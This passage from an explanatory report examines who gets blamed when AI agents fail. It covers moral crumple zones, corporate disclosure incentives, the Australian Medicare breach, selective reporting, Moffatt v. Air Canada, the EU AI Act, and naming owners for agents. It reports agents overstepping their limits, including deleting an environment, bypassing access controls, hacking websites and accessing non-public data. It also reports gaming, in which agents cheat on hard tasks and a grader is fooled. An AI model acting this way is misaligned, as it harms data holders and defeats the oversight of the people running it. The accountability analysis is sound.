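A small change in expected blame can alter what the clerk does. In the earlier example, the clerk takes an hour to read the day's payments and would catch an error about once every 50 working days. Suppose that taking the full blame for an error would cost the clerk $2,200 in lost pay and prospects, and that the clerk values the hour at $20.

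- If the clerk expects 51% of the blame, reading avoids an average personal loss of $22.44 a day, so it is worth the hour.
- If the clerk expects 42%, reading avoids only $18.48 a day, so it isn't.

The firm loses the same amount from unread payments in both cases. A clerk who expected 80% of the blame would read the payments whatever the firm called the agent, and one who expected 10% would never read them. The name changes the behaviour only of people who were nearly undecided, which may be why the drop in the experiment was only seven points.

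Blaming the agent is sometimes fair. If it regularly misreads partial deliveries, telling the clerks to be more careful would be a poor remedy. But blaming the agent is useful only if someone reports the problem to a person who can change its instructions or stop assigning it partial deliveries.

### The moral crumple zone

After a failure, a company can put too much blame on a person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, automation left operators or pilots to deal with a confusing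 emergency, and they then received much of the blame.

The NTSB blamed the Washington Metro collision on the managers who had ruled out manual driving, though it could have blamed the operator, who was alone at the front of the train.

Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on "user error, not AI error". This explanation partly fits Elish's description, because it protects a product that Amazon sells and leaves out the agent's reported decision to delete the environment. But Amazon can reasonably reply that people are responsible for controlling access, and that nobody can sensibly blame Kiro for the permissions it received.

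The "user" in "user error" could be several people. Somebody configured the overly broad role, somebody started Kiro with it and, by the *Financial Times*' account, somebody had decided to give AI tools their operator's permissions. If one engineer both configured the role and started the agent, "user error" fairly describes part of what happened. If an administrator configured the role and the engineer didn't know how much it allowed, calling it user error blames the engineer for other people's decisions. Amazon hasn't said publicly which it was. Its fix, compulsory peer review, was better than its explanation because it changed a procedure that everyone uses.

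One way to tell a crumple zone from fair blame is to ask whether another competent person would probably have done the same in that position. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. If a firm dismisses a developer for approving such a command after 180 other prompts that day, it will probably hire a replacement who would have approved it too. Blaming the developer would be much fairer if they had seen only two prompts that day and ignored a plain warning.

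Managers may blame the agent before a failure, and the company may blame the person using it afterwards. Neither blames whoever decided how much the agent could do and how many of its actions one person had to check.

### What a company gains by keeping quiet

Outsiders can judge who was responsible for a failure only if they learn about it. Suppose the invoice agent emails a list of suppliers' bank details to the wrong address. Telling the suppliers would cost the manufacturer $50,000 in lost business and staff time. Saying nothing would cost it $200,000 if somebody found out. Silence is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 25%, even though the suppliers would want to know. As a result, incidents that outsiders are likely to notice will come out, but those recorded only in the company's own logs may not.

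OpenAI's disclosures are the fullest public record of agents misbehaving at one company. Most come from training and testing, where OpenAI was both developer and deployer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 published cases by 16 October 2026. They dated from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Of the four cases it added that week, all from June, three had gone unnoticed until August or September.

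OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these reports, some of which are unflattering. It previously waited to collect several, but has now committed to releasing them quickly, even before it has fully fixed the behaviour (as Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes). One report shows a weakness in OpenAI's own training process, in which an automated grader marked some of an agent's answers correct although the agent had bypassed a website's access controls.

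OpenAI still largely chooses whether to disclose incidents involving its agents. Its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, but the company didn't announce this until outside researchers had documented it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Reuters reported that the company had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with criticism of another breach. Later in September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that researchers had found further undisclosed attacks, including some on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico.

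Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US would not cover these events. Johnston would rather expand the laws than rely on a voluntary scheme. Researchers who search for undisclosed incidents also help, because a greater chance of discovery makes it riskier to stay silent.

### The delay over Medicare

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI says the access was unintentional and did not reach patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)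 reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the breach. It didn't know about the breach for at least the first 44 days, then took between 10 and 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. The notice went to a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, although Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays and worries within the government.

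Australian law already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes proposals for a similar duty on AI companies whose products cause one. Such a rule would have limited the delay between discovery and disclosure to three days, but it would not have shortened the time taken to discover the intrusion. A deadline that starts at discovery can lengthen that time, because a company that doesn't search its logs has nothing to report. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to keep logs and monitor agents.

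The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, HeadTopics reports. The recommendations include compulsory reporting by a deadline, a new regulator and some protection from penalties for companies that report in time. That protection would be effective in the manufacturer's case. If it cut the cost of disclosure from $50,000 to $20,000, silence would pay only when the chance of discovery was below 10%.

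OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. They may be sincere, but the duty would also suit them, because a company that discloses voluntarily looks worse than a rival that says nothing. A duty that applied to both would remove that disadvantage.

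### How selective reporting distorts the record

Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents a year. One searches its logs carefully, finds 60 and publishes 30. The other rarely looks, finds ten and publishes two. Judging by the published figures, the first company's agents would look 15 times as dangerous, but only because it looked harder and published more of what it found. We therefore can't tell from OpenAI's 19 published cases whether its agents misbehave more than those of a company that has published none.

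They can't show how often OpenAI's own agents misbehave either. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a review of about 50 petabytes of data will take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. One report can cover several organisations, so this doesn't contradict the 19. The list can't be used to count incidents because it leaves out those that resemble earlier ones, so the most common kind is the most likely to be missing. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to show what kinds of thing can happen. The cluster in May and June could partly reflect which records OpenAI has searched.

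Companies also choose how to describe the cause of a failure. In their published reports on their agents' break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, and on tasks that were so hard they drove the agents to cheat, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Those explanations may be right but, as with "user error", an outsider without the logs can't check how much each cause contributed.

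Ordinary deployers publish much less than this. The public knows about the Kiro outage because four people spoke to a newspaper, and about PocketOS because its founder was angry enough to write about it. Both involved a sudden, visible loss. An invoice agent that overpays suppliers by 1% for a year might cost more than either, but nobody outside the company would hear of it, and the company itself might not notice. The published cases are therefore poor evidence of which failures are typical, though they are good evidence of what can go wrong.

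### What the law asks of deployers

A company generally can't escape responsibility to its customers by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said the customer could claim the discount after the trip, and the airline refused to pay it. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812.

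The case has limited force because it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information. But the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to an agent that takes the booking itself. The decision also settles only whether the company or the customer bears the loss, so the company can still choose which employee to blame.

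The European Union's AI Act covers people inside the company in more detail. Deployers of systems it classes as high-risk must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties do not yet apply. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

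Many agents will fall outside the rules even then, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is for. An agent that screens job applicants usually would, while one that matches invoices probably would not. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because companies build them to work largely without people. Responsibility, they add, is spread across the company that makes the model, the company that builds the agent and the deployer, who often knows the least about how the agent works.

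The Act's requirement for authority and competence is still a useful standard for companies it doesn't cover. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, someone with the right to press "refuse" has only formal authority, but they have a chance of real authority if they also have the training and time to understand the request.

### Naming one person for each agent

Wiles advises in HCAMag that every agent should have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong. Somebody has to renew the agent's credentials and notice when it is no longer useful, and an owner can do both. A clerk who spots a pattern of errors also has someone to tell, and blaming the agent becomes a less satisfactory answer.

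The experiment didn't test this remedy, however. No group had a separate named owner, and in every group the manager already signed off the documents. Managers still missed well over half the errors under every label. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) argues that many companies already name someone as accountable, and that doing so achieves less than they think.

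An owner who can't change anything is a moral crumple zone that the company has set up in advance. Consider four ways the invoice agent could fail, in each of which the clerk who approved the payment is the nearest human:

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The clerk had time to read a payment and didn't | The clerk |
| The clerk had 400 payments to approve that day | The manager who set the workload |
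| The agent used the finance director's login to change a supplier's bank details | Whoever asked for that login and whoever granted it |
| A model update made the agent misread partial deliveries | The vendor, and whoever put the update into use without testing it |

The owner should be someone with the power to stop the agent, reduce its permissions and limit how many payments each clerk is asked to approve. The clerk remains responsible for reading those payments, but only for as many as a person can read.

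An owner also needs enough time. If the manufacturer has 24 useful agents and each needs half an hour of attention a week, one owner would spend 12 hours a week on them. A busy finance director would not have time for this and would be their owner in name only. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question, so a firm should start by giving each owner a few agents and check how many problems the owner misses.

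An owner who alone answers for everything an agent does faces the same choice as a company deciding whether to disclose an error, and may hide a small one that would end their chance of promotion. If the owner is blamed for losses but gets no credit for savings, they also have a reason to keep a good agent switched off. The manufacturer could reduce both problems by treating promptly reported errors more leniently than concealed ones, and by counting the agent's savings as well as its mistakes in the owner's review.

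In addition to an owner, Wiles and colleagues recommend minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and rules that stop people from using a second review as a substitute for their own. For the invoice agent, the standard could be that reviewers open the invoice for every payment above $5,000. A rule could require anyone who passes a payment on to write down what they checked and what they couldn't resolve.

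The manufacturer might make the head of accounts payable the agent's owner, since that person sets the clerks' workload and hears first from unpaid suppliers. But the IT department controls the agent's permissions. If the head of accounts payable asks for a lower payment limit and IT takes two months to set it, IT should be responsible for any payment above the requested limit during those two months.
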